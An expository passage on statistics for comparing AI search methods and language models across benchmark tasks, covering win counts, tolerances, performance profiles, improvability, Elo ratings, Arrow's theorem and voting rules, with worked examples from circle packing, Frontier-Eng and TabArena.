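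With 47 tasks, a method needs about 31 wins to pass the test. *Frontier-Eng* compares Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-OSS-120B under several search methods. With ABMCTS, which explores a branching tree of solutions, Opus won 26 tasks, lost 20 and tied one, which isn't enough. With OpenEvolve, the published average ranks imply 30 wins, 13 losses and 4 ties for Opus. Splitting the ties evenly gives it 32 wins, which is enough.

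Demšar argues against counting only wins that are statistically significant on their own task, which some researchers do because a narrow win may be luck. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B on all of 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin. Counting only significant wins would give a score of zero to zero, even though chance could not explain all 1,000 wins.

#### One run or several

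The sign test doesn't account for variation between runs, and each of ShinkaEvolve's nine scores comes from a single run. On circle packing, repeats support the score. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times from the minimal starting program used for the table, and all three runs reached 2.63598. With a different starting program, which places the circles in rings, only one run in three did. If the table had used those three runs, and the other two had ended below sequential sampling's 2.63590, sequential sampling would have won two of three comparisons on this problem instead of losing. Its average over the nine problems would have risen from 0.56 to 0.63.

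*Frontier-Eng* ran GPT-5.4 on all 47 tasks a second time under the same protocol and kept the second set of results. The model's average rank among nine models improved from 5.68 to 3.54, which moved it from the lower part of the table to first place.

### When two scores count as equal

Computers store most numbers only approximately, so two runs that find the same packing may return slightly different scores. A comparison therefore needs a tolerance. Gideoni and colleagues use the default setting of a function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, which treats $a$ and $b$ as equal if

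$$|a-b|\le 10^{-8}+10^{-5}\,|b|.$$

Circle packing scores are near 2.636, so the tolerance is about 0.000026. ShinkaEvolve leads sequential sampling by 0.00008, about three times the tolerance, so the gap counts as a full loss for sequential sampling. The same gap would be a tie in the distance-ratio problem, where scores are near 12.889 and the tolerance is about 0.00013.

The tolerance brings back some of the dependence on scale that counting wins was meant to remove. Adding 10 to every circle-packing score would preserve their order, but the tolerance would grow to about 0.000126 and the loss would become a tie. The default is also unsuitable for very small numbers, according to NumPy's documentation. For example, it treats 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 as equal.

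The rule can count a new record as a tie. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the tolerance is about 0.0000038, so at the published precision AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 ties with the earlier record of 0.380927. A mathematician would call this an improvement, because a proved bound of 0.380924 is strictly stronger.

A single tolerance therefore can't suit every task. Benchmark designers can set one for each task, based on the evaluator's numerical error, and publish it with the results. In the kissing problem it can be zero, because the scores are whole numbers. In circle packing, designers would also have to decide whether a gap of 0.00008 matters. The two solutions may arrange the circles differently, or they may share an arrangement that only one has finished adjusting, and designers can't tell which from the scores alone.

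With nine tasks, changing one result moves the win rate noticeably. Gideoni and colleagues generated somewhat more programs than the $20 budget allowed. If all of them are included, sequential sampling ties with ShinkaEvolve on circle packing instead of losing, which gives it four wins, three ties and two losses. Its share of problems matched or won rises from 6/9 to 7/9, and its win rate with ties counted as half rises from 0.56 to 0.61.

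An earlier version of the work, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), gave different counts. It reported that sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on seven of the same nine problems. Another abstract of that version reported that independent sampling did so on eight, compared with four in the later paper. Someone who read only that abstract would have concluded that the simplest method almost never lost.

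### What the count assumes about tasks

Counting wins removes the units within each task, but combining tasks still requires judging how much each one matters. In an unweighted count, every win counts the same, so sequential sampling's win on the kissing number, for example, cancels its loss on circle packing. Someone who cares more about one of these problems can give it a larger weight, but the scores don't determine how large that weight should be.

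Weighting tasks equally also gives groups of similar tasks more influence. Suppose a benchmark added packings of 27, 28 and 29 circles, and ShinkaEvolve won all three for the same reason it won with 26. Sequential sampling's record would change from four wins and three losses to four wins and six losses, although the new tasks would add little information about the methods.

The nine problems have a milder version of this imbalance. Gideoni and colleagues took three from analysis, two from combinatorics and four from geometry. If a tie counts as half a win, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve have equal scores in analysis and in combinatorics. Sequential sampling's whole lead comes from geometry, where it scores 2.5 out of 4.

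Similar tasks also make a count look more certain than it is, because the sign test assumes that tasks are independent. In the per-task rankings from *Frontier-Eng*, GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 on 31 of the 47 tasks, but similar tasks often have the same winner. GPT-5.4 wins all five inventory tasks and all three cryptography tasks, while Opus wins all three job-scheduling tasks and all three structural-design tasks.

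If each of the benchmark's 18 subfields counts as one win for the model that won more often in it, GPT-5.4 leads by 13 to 5. Its share rises from 66 per cent (31 to 16) to 72 per cent, but the evidence is weaker. Equal models would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 about one time in ten, compared with about one time in 25 for 31 to 16.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the average probability of improvement as the chance of winning on a randomly selected task, meaning one drawn from the benchmark. The result extends to a wider domain only if the benchmark's tasks are typical of that domain, and designers rarely choose tasks at random. When each task has only one or two runs, Agarwal and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result.

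For the nine problems, this gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.28 to 0.83 for sequential sampling's win rate of 0.56 against ShinkaEvolve. The calculation treats the nine problems as a random sample, so it can't correct for a biased choice of problems.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, used 600 recorded runs to compare three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks. They gave both sides the same number of tokens and removed solutions that exploited flaws in the evaluator. On four of the tasks, each evolutionary method's advantage over sampling was 5 per cent or less. On the fifth, the advantages were 23 to 28 per cent. A benchmark could therefore strongly favour evolution or show little reason to use it, depending on how many tasks like the fifth it includes.

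## How much the size of a win matters

A count of wins treats narrow wins and huge ones the same. When Gideoni and colleagues tested their simple methods on ten Kaggle competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE on six. Its error was 0.0616 against AIDE's 0.0619 in a competition on predicting the properties of transparent conductors, and 5.98 against 11.46 in one on predicting New York taxi fares.

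Both entries in the taxi comparison were poor next to the median human competitor, who had an error of 3.60, so the large gap between them matters less than it seems to. Gideoni and colleagues give a similar reason for not comparing margins. In circle packing, a gap of about 0.0001 matters near the best known score but usually matters very little elsewhere. They therefore compare only which method won, and accept that this makes the result on any single task less informative.

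### A steady program and an erratic one

One program from the previous section always scores 20 per cent on a test, and the other scores 12 per cent nine times in ten and 100 per cent once in ten. The steady program wins 90 per cent of single comparisons, but the erratic one has the higher mean:

$$0.9\times 12 + 0.1\times 100 = 20.8.$$

The erratic program is slightly better for someone who runs it every day and earns a fixed amount per correct answer. But someone who has one attempt and needs at least 15 per cent should choose the steady program, because it always reaches that score and the erratic one reaches it one time in ten.

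The erratic program is much better for someone who needs a single record and can keep the best of many runs, because the steady one will never exceed 20 per cent. The search for mathematical constructions is often like this, because the evaluator can check every candidate and one good construction is enough. However, at $20 each, the 22 runs needed for a 90 per cent chance of a perfect score cost $440.

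The erratic program's lead in mean score is also fragile. It disappears if the chance of a perfect score is 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 10. If each program were run ten times, the erratic one would get no perfect scores about 35 per cent of the time, and its measured mean would then be 12.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, because a few outliers can dominate an ordinary mean. The erratic program's interquartile mean is 12, since its perfect scores all fall in the top quarter. Dropping them makes sense if they are useless flukes, but it would hide the program's main attraction from someone looking for a record.

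The ranking by mean also depends on the scale. The erratic program's geometric mean is only 14.8, so the steady program leads on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary mean suits test questions because it gives the expected share of correct answers. There is no similar reason to prefer one scale for a sum of radii when the aim is to compare search methods.

### When one problem pulls down an average

The same disagreement can arise across tasks. On the ten ALE-Bench problems, the two simple methods had higher average scores than ShinkaEvolve and eight wins each. But a poor result on one problem, ahc039, lowered sequential sampling's average. Gideoni and colleagues suggest this problem may be an outlier.

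One bad result can outweigh many good ones in an average. If a method beats its rival by 50 points on each of nine problems but loses by 500 on the tenth, its average score is 5 points lower than its rival's.

Whether the tenth problem should have so much influence depends on why the method did badly on it. Sequential sampling had only one trial on each problem, so it may have been unlucky on ahc039. It may instead be weak on problems of that kind, which would matter to anyone who expects to meet more of them. Repeating the run would help to separate these explanations, but dropping the problem after seeing the result would not.

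### Performance profiles

A performance profile keeps some information about margins and limits the influence of any one problem. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, introduced it to compare solvers, which are programs for numerical optimisation, by their running times. They divide each solver's time on a problem by the fastest solver's time:

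$$r_{p,s}=\frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}},$$

where $t_{p,s}$ is the time that solver $s$ takes on problem $p$. The profile $\rho_s(\tau)$ is the share of problems on which this ratio is at most $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ it gives the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, including ties. At $\tau = 2$ it gives the share on which the solver took at most twice as long as the fastest. Failed runs stay in the calculation as problems that the solver never finishes, so at very large $\tau$ the curve shows how often the solver succeeds at all.

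In one comparison of solvers, LOQO was fastest on about 61 per cent of the problems. SNOPT was fastest less often than LOQO or MINOS, but it solved more than 90 per cent of the problems when allowed more than 40 times the best time. A user who chose by counting wins would have picked LOQO, even if their main concern was getting an answer.

We can do the same for the nine mathematical problems by using ratios of scores instead of times. The table shows how often each $20 method came within a given margin of the best of the three.

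| Method | Best or tied | Within 1% | Within 2% | Within 3% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 5/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 |
| Independent sampling | 4/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 |
| Sequential sampling | 5/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |

ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling reach the best score equally often, but when they fall short, sequential sampling comes closer. Its worst ratio is 1.018, on the second autocorrelation inequality, while ShinkaEvolve's is 1.09, on the kissing number.

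Changing the results on one problem can move a profile by at most one divided by the number of problems, so a very bad result on one of ten problems lowers it by at most 0.1 at any margin. Dolan and Moré also point out that the curve shows every cut-off for a "competitive" result, so there is no need to choose one arbitrarily. But the margins in the table are percentages of a score, and they have the weakness of all such ratios. Any circle packing that scores above about 2.61 is within 1 per cent of the best, even if it is far from a record.

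Another limitation of performance profiles is that, with three or more methods, they show which method is most often close to the best but don't reliably rank the others (*Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, 2018). Gould and Scott, in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, advise caution when using such profiles to judge relative performance.

Suppose solver A takes 1 second on each of three problems, B takes 2, 2 and 10 seconds, and C takes 3, 3 and 1. B is within a factor of 2 of the fastest time on two problems and C on only one, so B looks better than C. If we remove A, C is within a factor of 2 on all three problems while B is still within it on only two, so C looks better. Gould and Scott suggest drawing a series of profiles, each time leaving out the solver that came top.

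#### How a shift brings the units back

Dolan and Moré's ratio works because running time is positive and has a true zero. *Frontier-Eng* computes its profile from scores shifted so that the worst score on each task becomes 1. This shift makes the result depend on the unit, as the truss example showed.

Three of the benchmark's tasks measure the speed of cryptographic code in megabits per second (Mbps). Suppose the slowest program reaches 100 Mbps and the fastest 200.

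| Unit | Scores | Shifted scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megabits per second | 100 and 200 | 1 and 101 | 101 |
| Gigabits per second | 0.1 and 0.2 | 1 and 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without the shift, the ratio is 2 in either unit. With it, the slower program is either far behind or just close enough to count as near-best at a margin of 1.1, depending on the unit. The shifted ratio also depends on which other programs are in the comparison. If a third program reaches only 50 Mbps, the shifted scores of the first two become 51 and 151, and their ratio falls from 101 to about 3.

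*Frontier-Eng* reports that GPT-5.4 was best on 24 of its 47 tasks and within the 1.1 margin on 33. Only the second count depends on the units of the scores. On tasks scored between 0 and 1, a method can trail the best by 0.1 and still fall within the margin. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that the margin no longer refers to a share of the original best score, and call this a necessary trade-off for including both positive and negative scores. For structural weights, at least, they could avoid the problem by comparing the weights directly. A truss of 5,100 kilograms is 1.02 times as heavy as one of 5,000, and the ratio is the same in tonnes.

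### Improvability

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, use a different measure of margin. Their benchmark compares programs that learn to predict one column of a data table from the others, using 51 datasets. A program's improvability on a dataset is the percentage by which the best program's error is lower than its own:

$$\frac{\text{error}-\text{best error}}{\text{error}}\times 100\%.$$

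If a program has an error of 0.10 and the best has 0.08, the first program's improvability is 20 per cent, because its error would have to fall by that much to match the best. Lower is better, and the best program scores 0. The benchmark averages improvability over all datasets, and since no value can exceed 100 per cent, one terrible result has limited influence on the average. According to *RamanBench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing chemical spectra, Erickson and colleagues added improvability after reviewers objected that their main measure, which uses only wins and losses, ignored the size of each win.

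Comparing systems by average rank can put them in a different order from comparing them by how close they come to the best result. For its first results, TabArena tested combinations of several tuned versions of the same program. The combination for LightGBM had a better average rank than the one for CatBoost, at 9.9 against 11.6. But CatBoost's combination was closer to the best result on average, with an improvability of 7.6 per cent against 8.3.

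Improvability requires an error measure with a meaningful zero, which many optimisation tasks lack. In circle packing, if we define error as the shortfall from the best known total, 2.635983, sequential sampling's packing has an improvability of about 96 per cent relative to ShinkaEvolve's. If we use the shortfall from the proved upper bound of 2.7169 instead, the same packing's improvability is about 0.1 per cent. Even when zero error is possible, the measure can exaggerate tiny differences. An error of 0.0002 against a best of 0.0001 gives an improvability of 50 per cent, although both programs are nearly perfect.

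The measure also depends on which programs take part, because a new best result raises the improvability of all the others. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this by also reporting how much each method raises or lowers error relative to one fixed reference method, which doesn't change when a new competitor is added.

Improvability doesn't solve the problem for someone looking for a record, either. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) added to TabArena's results an imaginary program that came either first or last on every dataset. Even when it came first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten on four of the benchmark's five main measures, including improvability. They propose also counting the datasets on which a program alone reaches the best performance, after allowing for chance variation. That count is useful to someone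 who can try several programs on each problem and keep the best result.

### Reporting the margin with the win rate

The simplest remedy is to publish both win rates and margins. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a prediction model for data tables, gives pairwise win rates as well as improvability. When tasks have unrelated units, researchers can list each margin in the task's own unit. Sequential sampling's win rate of 0.56 against ShinkaEvolve would then appear alongside a lead of 36 spheres in the kissing problem and a deficit of 0.00008 in total radius in circle packing. Readers who know a problem can then judge its margin without relying on someone else's conversion between spheres and radii.

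Another option is to count a win only when the gap exceeds a stated minimum, and to treat smaller gaps as ties. This differs from requiring statistical significance, since with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. The choice of minimum can change the result, as in the ten Kaggle competitions.

| What counts as a win | Sequential sampling's wins, ties, losses against AIDE | Win rate, ties counting half |
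|---|---|---|
| Any better score | 6, 0, 4 | 0.60 |
| A score at least 1% better than AIDE's, or worse for a loss | 2, 4, 4 | 0.40 |
| A better medal | 2, 6, 2 | 0.50 |

The 1 per cent rule reverses the result because four of sequential sampling's six wins were by less than 1 per cent. Two of those four were in the competitions on English text and toxic comments, where a gain that small was worth a silver medal.

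A single percentage is therefore a poor minimum winning margin for tasks with different scales. Benchmark designers can set a minimum for each task in its own unit, such as one sphere for the kissing number or, for a data centre, the smallest saving that would repay the cost of installing a new controller. They should do so before they see the results. Under the 1 per cent rule, one of sequential sampling's two remaining wins had a margin of 1.04 per cent, so a minimum of 1.1 per cent would have made it a tie too.

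## From pairwise wins to rankings and ratings

Comparing nine methods in pairs gives 36 win rates, but most readers of a benchmark want one list from best to worst. Designers usually produce that list by averaging ranks or by fitting ratings such as Elo. Both use only wins, ties and losses, so the units of the scores still don't matter. But a method's position now depends on which other methods are in the table.

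### Average rank

To compute an average rank, designers sort the methods on each task, give rank 1 to the best, and average each method's ranks over all tasks. Tied methods each get the mean of the ranks they occupy. In one *Frontier-Eng* task, on how often to reorder eight products, two of nine language models tied for best, so each got 1.5. The next six tied for ranks 3 to 8, so each got 5.5, and the last model got 9.

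The benchmark's main measure is average rank. The benchmark has 47 tasks in five categories of eight to ten tasks, ranging from computing to the physical sciences. Each task comes with a working starting program and an evaluator that the AI system can't change. In a battery-charging task, for example, the starting program charges at a constant current, and a simulator checks every charging plan against limits on voltage, temperature and wear. A plan that breaks a limit uses up budget but can't be the final answer. Each model had 100 iterations of OpenEvolve per task. A model that found no improvement kept the starting program's score, so every model has a rank on every task.

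Average rank is a win rate in another form. A method's rank on a task is 1 plus the number of rivals that beat it, with each tie adding a half. If a method has average rank $R$ among $M$ methods, its average win rate against the others is

$$\frac{M-R}{M-1}.$$

GPT-5.4's average rank of 3.54 therefore means it won 68 per cent of its comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.6's 3.63 means it won 67 per cent. Yet GPT-5.4 beat Opus on 31 of the 47 tasks. The averages are so close because GPT-5.4 came last on eight tasks, and each last place counts as eight losses, only one of which is to Opus. Opus came last outright on only two tasks.

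The rerun that improved GPT-5.4's average rank from 5.68 to 3.54 raised its average win rate from 42 to 68 per cent. The nine models' ranks on each task always add up to 45, so the other eight models' average ranks worsened by a mean of about 0.27, although their results hadn't changed. Average ranks in the table range from 3.54 to 6.71, so the rerun moved GPT-5.4 by about two thirds of the full range. The other models were not rerun, so it is unknown how far their ranks would have moved.

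### Bradley–Terry and Elo

The Bradley–Terry model gives each method a positive strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}.$$

A method of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Fitting the model means choosing the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. An Elo rating puts the same idea on a logarithmic scale, with $R = 400\log_{10}s$ plus any constant:

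$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

If A is 400 points ahead, its chance of winning is $1/(1+10^{-1}) = 10/11$, or about 91 per cent. If it is 100 points ahead, the chance is 64 per cent. A 75 per cent win rate means odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a gap of $400\log_{10}3$, or about 191 points.

Ratings can also change one result at a time, as in chess. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, rates language models for use in banking from their published benchmark scores. Every model starts at 1500. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

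$$K(S-E),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $E$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply. With $K=32$, a win between equals is worth 16 points, while a win by a model that was already 400 points ahead is worth about 3. Hudson lowers $K$ for benchmarks that few recent models have attempted or that no longer separate the best models.

Ratings have an advantage over average ranks when results are missing. Hudson's data cover 288 models and 452 benchmarks, and many models have no score on many benchmarks. Averaging ranks requires some way to fill the gaps, but Elo can compare two models on the benchmarks they share.

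When no results are missing, a Bradley–Terry fit puts the methods in the same order as their average ranks. This is because the fitted strengths make each method's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and a stronger method always has more expected wins against the same opponents. The ratings also measure the size of the gaps between methods.

### Whether a rating is a true scale

Elo ratings seem to provide the interval scale that raw scores lack, because a gap of a given size always corresponds to the same chance of winning. This works only if one number per method can account for all the pairwise results. For example, if A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds, the model implies that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, which may not hold for real methods.

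The table shows a small test on the three $20 methods from the nine-problem comparison. Each method is given one rating, and the table compares the win rates predicted from these ratings with the actual ones, counting ties as half a win.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential sampling against ShinkaEvolve | 0.56 | 13 points | 0.52 |
| ShinkaEvolve against independent sampling | 0.67 | 93 points | 0.63 |
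| Sequential against independent sampling | 0.61 | 106 points | 0.65 |

Each prediction is wrong by about a third of one task, which is no evidence against the model when there are only nine tasks. The fit is also reasonable in a larger comparison of prediction programs. Prior Labs report that, on the 15 largest datasets in TabArena, the strongest version of their program leads a rival, AutoGluon, by 220 points and beats it 82 per cent of the time. The formula predicts 78 per cent for a lead of that size.

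Even a perfectly fitted rating scale would measure chances of winning, not solution quality or effort. If a search method gains a final adjustment that improves every result by a tiny amount, the new version beats the old one every time, and no finite rating gap can describe that record.

For example, if a method wins all nine tasks, the probability of that result is 42 per cent with a gap of 400 points, 91 per cent with 800 and 99 per cent with 1,200. The fit keeps improving as the gap grows. One remedy is to add an imaginary tie, which makes the record 9.5 to 0.5 and the gap 512 points. But a method that won 47 out of 47 would then lead by 791 points, so the gap depends on how many tasks the benchmark has. Chess-style updates don't solve the problem either, because an unbeaten method gains a little more with each pass through the results. Hudson's program stops after 20 passes.

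### How ratings depend on the field

If we fit ratings to sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve alone, sequential sampling's win rate of 0.56 puts it 39 points ahead. Adding independent sampling cuts that lead to 13 points, even though the results between the first two methods are unchanged. The lead shrinks because ShinkaEvolve did better against independent sampling than sequential sampling did.

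Ratings can also hide a drop in performance that affects every system being compared. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) present DiscoGen, a program that generates tasks in which an AI agent writes parts of a machine-learning algorithm. They tested three language models on a fixed set of these tasks and also rated the standard human-written code. In some tasks the agent had to write one part, and in others every editable part. The ratings below come from datasets that the agents hadn't seen.

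| | Valid solutions, one part | Elo, one part | Valid solutions, all parts | Elo, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard code | – | 1133 | – | 1388 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 999 | 40.5% | 1007 |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 924 | 39.3% | 1010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5% | 944 | 17.8% | 595 |

DeepSeek produced valid solutions much less often when it had to write every part, yet its rating rose by 8 points. The standard code gained 255 points because its opponents did worse. Each column of ratings averages 1000, so a rating only measures how a method compares with the others in the same column.

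The ratings also combine quality with reliability. When Goldie and colleagues compared two language models, the one with more valid runs won, however good the other's solutions were. They didn't apply this rule when comparing models with the standard code. GPT-OSS-120B's rating is 595, with a 95 per cent range of 142 to 758, which is too wide to support precise claims about the gap.

#### A ten-point gap in banking

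Hudson converts the ratings to another scale before publishing them. He groups the benchmarks by kind of work, such as processing information, and calculates for each kind

$$50+10\,\frac{R-\bar{R}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' ratings. He writes that a ten-point gap "always means the same thing", a full standard deviation, however many benchmarks the work involves.

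A ten-point gap is always one standard deviation, but the size of a standard deviation in the original ratings can differ between kinds of work. If it is 100 for one kind and 400 for another, a ten-point gap predicts a 64 per cent win rate in the first and 91 per cent in the second.

The gap between two models also depends on which other models are included. Suppose three models have original ratings of 1400, 1500 and 1600. The best model leads the second by 12.2 points on the new scale. If a model rated 1000 joins and the other ratings stay the same, the lead shrinks to 4.4 points, although the best model's predicted win rate against the second is still 64 per cent.

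Hudson acknowledges that the meaning of a score of 50 shifts as models enter, and reports that established models usually move by less than 2 points between updates. That makes the scores fairly steady over short periods, but it doesn't make gaps comparable across kinds of work. This matters because he proposes using the number of points by which a backup model trails to judge how much performance would be lost by switching to it.

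#### Rating against human contestants

A large field of human contestants gives a steadier reference. *ALE-Bench* (2025) takes its 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a series of programming competitions with numerical scores. A typical contest attracts about 1,000 people. The benchmark gives the distribution of ratings for everyone who had entered at least five contests by May 2025, so a reader can see what share of these experienced contestants a given rating exceeds. One more entrant moves anyone's rank by at most one place in about 1,000, compared with one place in nine in the table of language models.

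The human ratings still depend on contest conditions. Some contests last about four hours and others one or two weeks, and participants often beat the best contest score when they keep working afterwards.

### Cycles

Sometimes no ranking agrees with all the pairwise results. In this example, three methods compete on three tasks.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
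| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Whichever method we rank first, another beats it on two of the three tasks. All three have an average rank of 2 and would get the same Elo rating, which predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pair, but in each pair one method actually wins 67 per cent of the time.

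Cycles also occur in real benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, by accuracy, answering time and length of answer. One model beat another if it was better on two of the three. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length.

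They found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched through different combinations of three measures for each subject, and a single cycle was enough for the subject to count. In a broader test with many sets of models and measures, the majority results formed a consistent ranking in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings.

### When newcomers change the order

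Average ranks always produce an ordering, but adding methods can reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose A beats B on two tasks out of three, so A has the better average rank. If C and D are then added, and both finish between B and A on the third task but behind both on the other two, B has the better average rank.

| | A and B only | With C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
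| Task 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Average rank of A | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Average rank of B | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Adding C and D moves B ahead of A, even though C and D both lose to B on every task. They finish between B and A on task 3, so A drops from one place behind B to three places behind. An Elo fit also reverses the order, because it ranks the systems by their total wins.

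Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect when they averaged ranks over accuracy, time and length. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2 put Claude behind both. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped one place in the time ranking. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

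### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. In a benchmark, the tasks are the voters and the methods are the candidates. With at least two tasks and three methods, no rule for combining the tasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible set of results.
- If one method beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
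- The order of two methods depends only on how each task orders those two.
- No single task always decides the result.

Counting majority wins breaks the first condition when there is a cycle. Average rank breaks the third.

A simplified case with three tasks and no ties shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose a rule treats all tasks alike and all methods alike, and orders any two methods using only their own results. It must then handle every 2–1 split in the same way. Favouring the method with two wins produces a cycle in the earlier example, and favouring the method with one win reverses that cycle.

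The only other option is to call every 2–1 split a tie. Suppose three methods rank B-A-C, A-C-B and A-B-C on three tasks. A ties with B, and B ties with C, so A would also have to tie with C in a consistent ranking. But A beats C on all three tasks, so it must rank above C. Arrow's theorem is more general, because it doesn't require the rule to treat all tasks and methods alike.

The theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the results on each task. It does not apply to averages of scores rescaled between fixed anchors, because those also use the size of the differences. Using such averages means assuming that a rescaled difference of 0.1 is worth the same on every task.

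#### What a shared structure restores

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible set of results, but real results often follow a pattern. Suppose three search methods divide the same budget into 1, 4 or 16 separate runs. If each task has an ideal number of runs, and results get worse the further a method is from it, the method with 4 runs is never the worst of the three. A cycle among three methods requires each to come last on some task, so no cycle can occur here.

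Economists call such rankings single-peaked. When rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority wins give a consistent ranking that meets Arrow's other three conditions. Gordienko and colleagues describe two other patterns that have this effect. In one, every set of methods splits into two groups, and each voter puts one whole group above the other. In the other, any two voters disagree about at most one pair of methods.

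They checked how often these patterns occur in the MMLU results, treating measures such as accuracy and time as the voters. In 47 per cent of the combinations of models and measures they tried, at least one pattern held for all 57 subjects. Three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent majority ranking, while one measure of accuracy combined with time and length did so in 81 per cent of cases.

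A consistent ranking can exist without any of these patterns. Of the 80 datasets in another collection, only four had one of the patterns, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. On 21 others, one model beat every other model, though the rest formed a cycle. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group. This gave a useful shortlist for 18 of the 19.

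Their method also works when tasks are the voters, so designers of optimisation benchmarks could run the same checks. Passing them would justify a ranking but wouldn't show how far apart the ranked systems are.

### Other voting rules

*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applies eight voting rules to benchmarks. One rule counts only first places. The Borda rule gives points for every place and ranks methods in the same order as their average rank does. The Copeland rule counts how many rivals a method beats by majority and subtracts the number that beat it.

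To test how much adding systems affects a ranking, Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and added the other 28 one at a time. The order of the first two changed about eight times on average under the Borda rule and about three times under the Copeland rule. Their order by mean score never changed, because a system's mean doesn't depend on the other systems. But mean scores depend on the units, so designers must choose between a ranking that depends on which other systems are included and one that depends on the units. The Copeland rule also left six systems tied, while the Borda rule left none.

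In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) recommend the Kemeny consensus, which is the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the tasks' own rankings, counted over all pairs of methods. In the example with C and D, the order A-B-C-D disagrees only with task 3, and only on the three pairs that include A. Every other order has more disagreements, so A stays ahead of B. In the cycle, three orders tie with four disagreements each, so the rule doesn't give a single ranking.

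Finding the Kemeny consensus can take too long when there are many methods, so Colombo and colleagues approximate it by adding up ranks. The approximation puts B ahead of A in the example with C and D, so adding new methods can again change the order of existing ones.

They also tested the effect of a change of scale by simulating 20 systems on 20 tasks and multiplying the scores on one task by a constant. In one setting, doubling that task's scores gave the ranking by mean score an error of more than 90 per cent. That is surprisingly high if it means the share of pairs in the wrong order, because a random order would get only about half of them wrong. The ranking by ranks didn't change, because the order within each task stayed the same.

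In a small example from the same paper, three systems compete on six tasks where lower scores are better. Their total scores are 16.72 for A, 19.61 for B and 20.23 for C. A wins because of task 3, where the scores are 10, 13 and 15. If we express task 3 in a unit ten times larger, the totals become 7.72, 7.91 and 6.73, and C moves from last to first. C is first in either unit if we compare the systems by their ranks on each task instead of their total scores.

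### Near-duplicate tasks and methods

Near-duplicate tasks shift ratings just as they shift counts of wins. If ShinkaEvolve won three extra circle-packing tasks, as in the earlier example, sequential sampling's win rate against it would drop from 5/9 to 5/12, and its 39-point rating lead would become a 58-point deficit.

Hudson's benchmarks for analysing data include a dozen that are versions of MMLU or modelled on it, including both "french-mmlu" and "mmlu-french". His weights probably reduce the influence of the older ones, which no longer distinguish between the best models, but they don't depend on how much two benchmarks overlap.

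Rofin and colleagues suggest giving each group of related tasks the same total weight. If the four circle packings formed one group, each would count as a quarter of a task, and sequential sampling's lead would return to 39 points. Designers can find possible duplicates by checking whether two tasks rank the methods in the same order. Goldie and colleagues found an average rank correlation of about 0.4 between their tasks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They ranked very few systems, so this is only a rough check.

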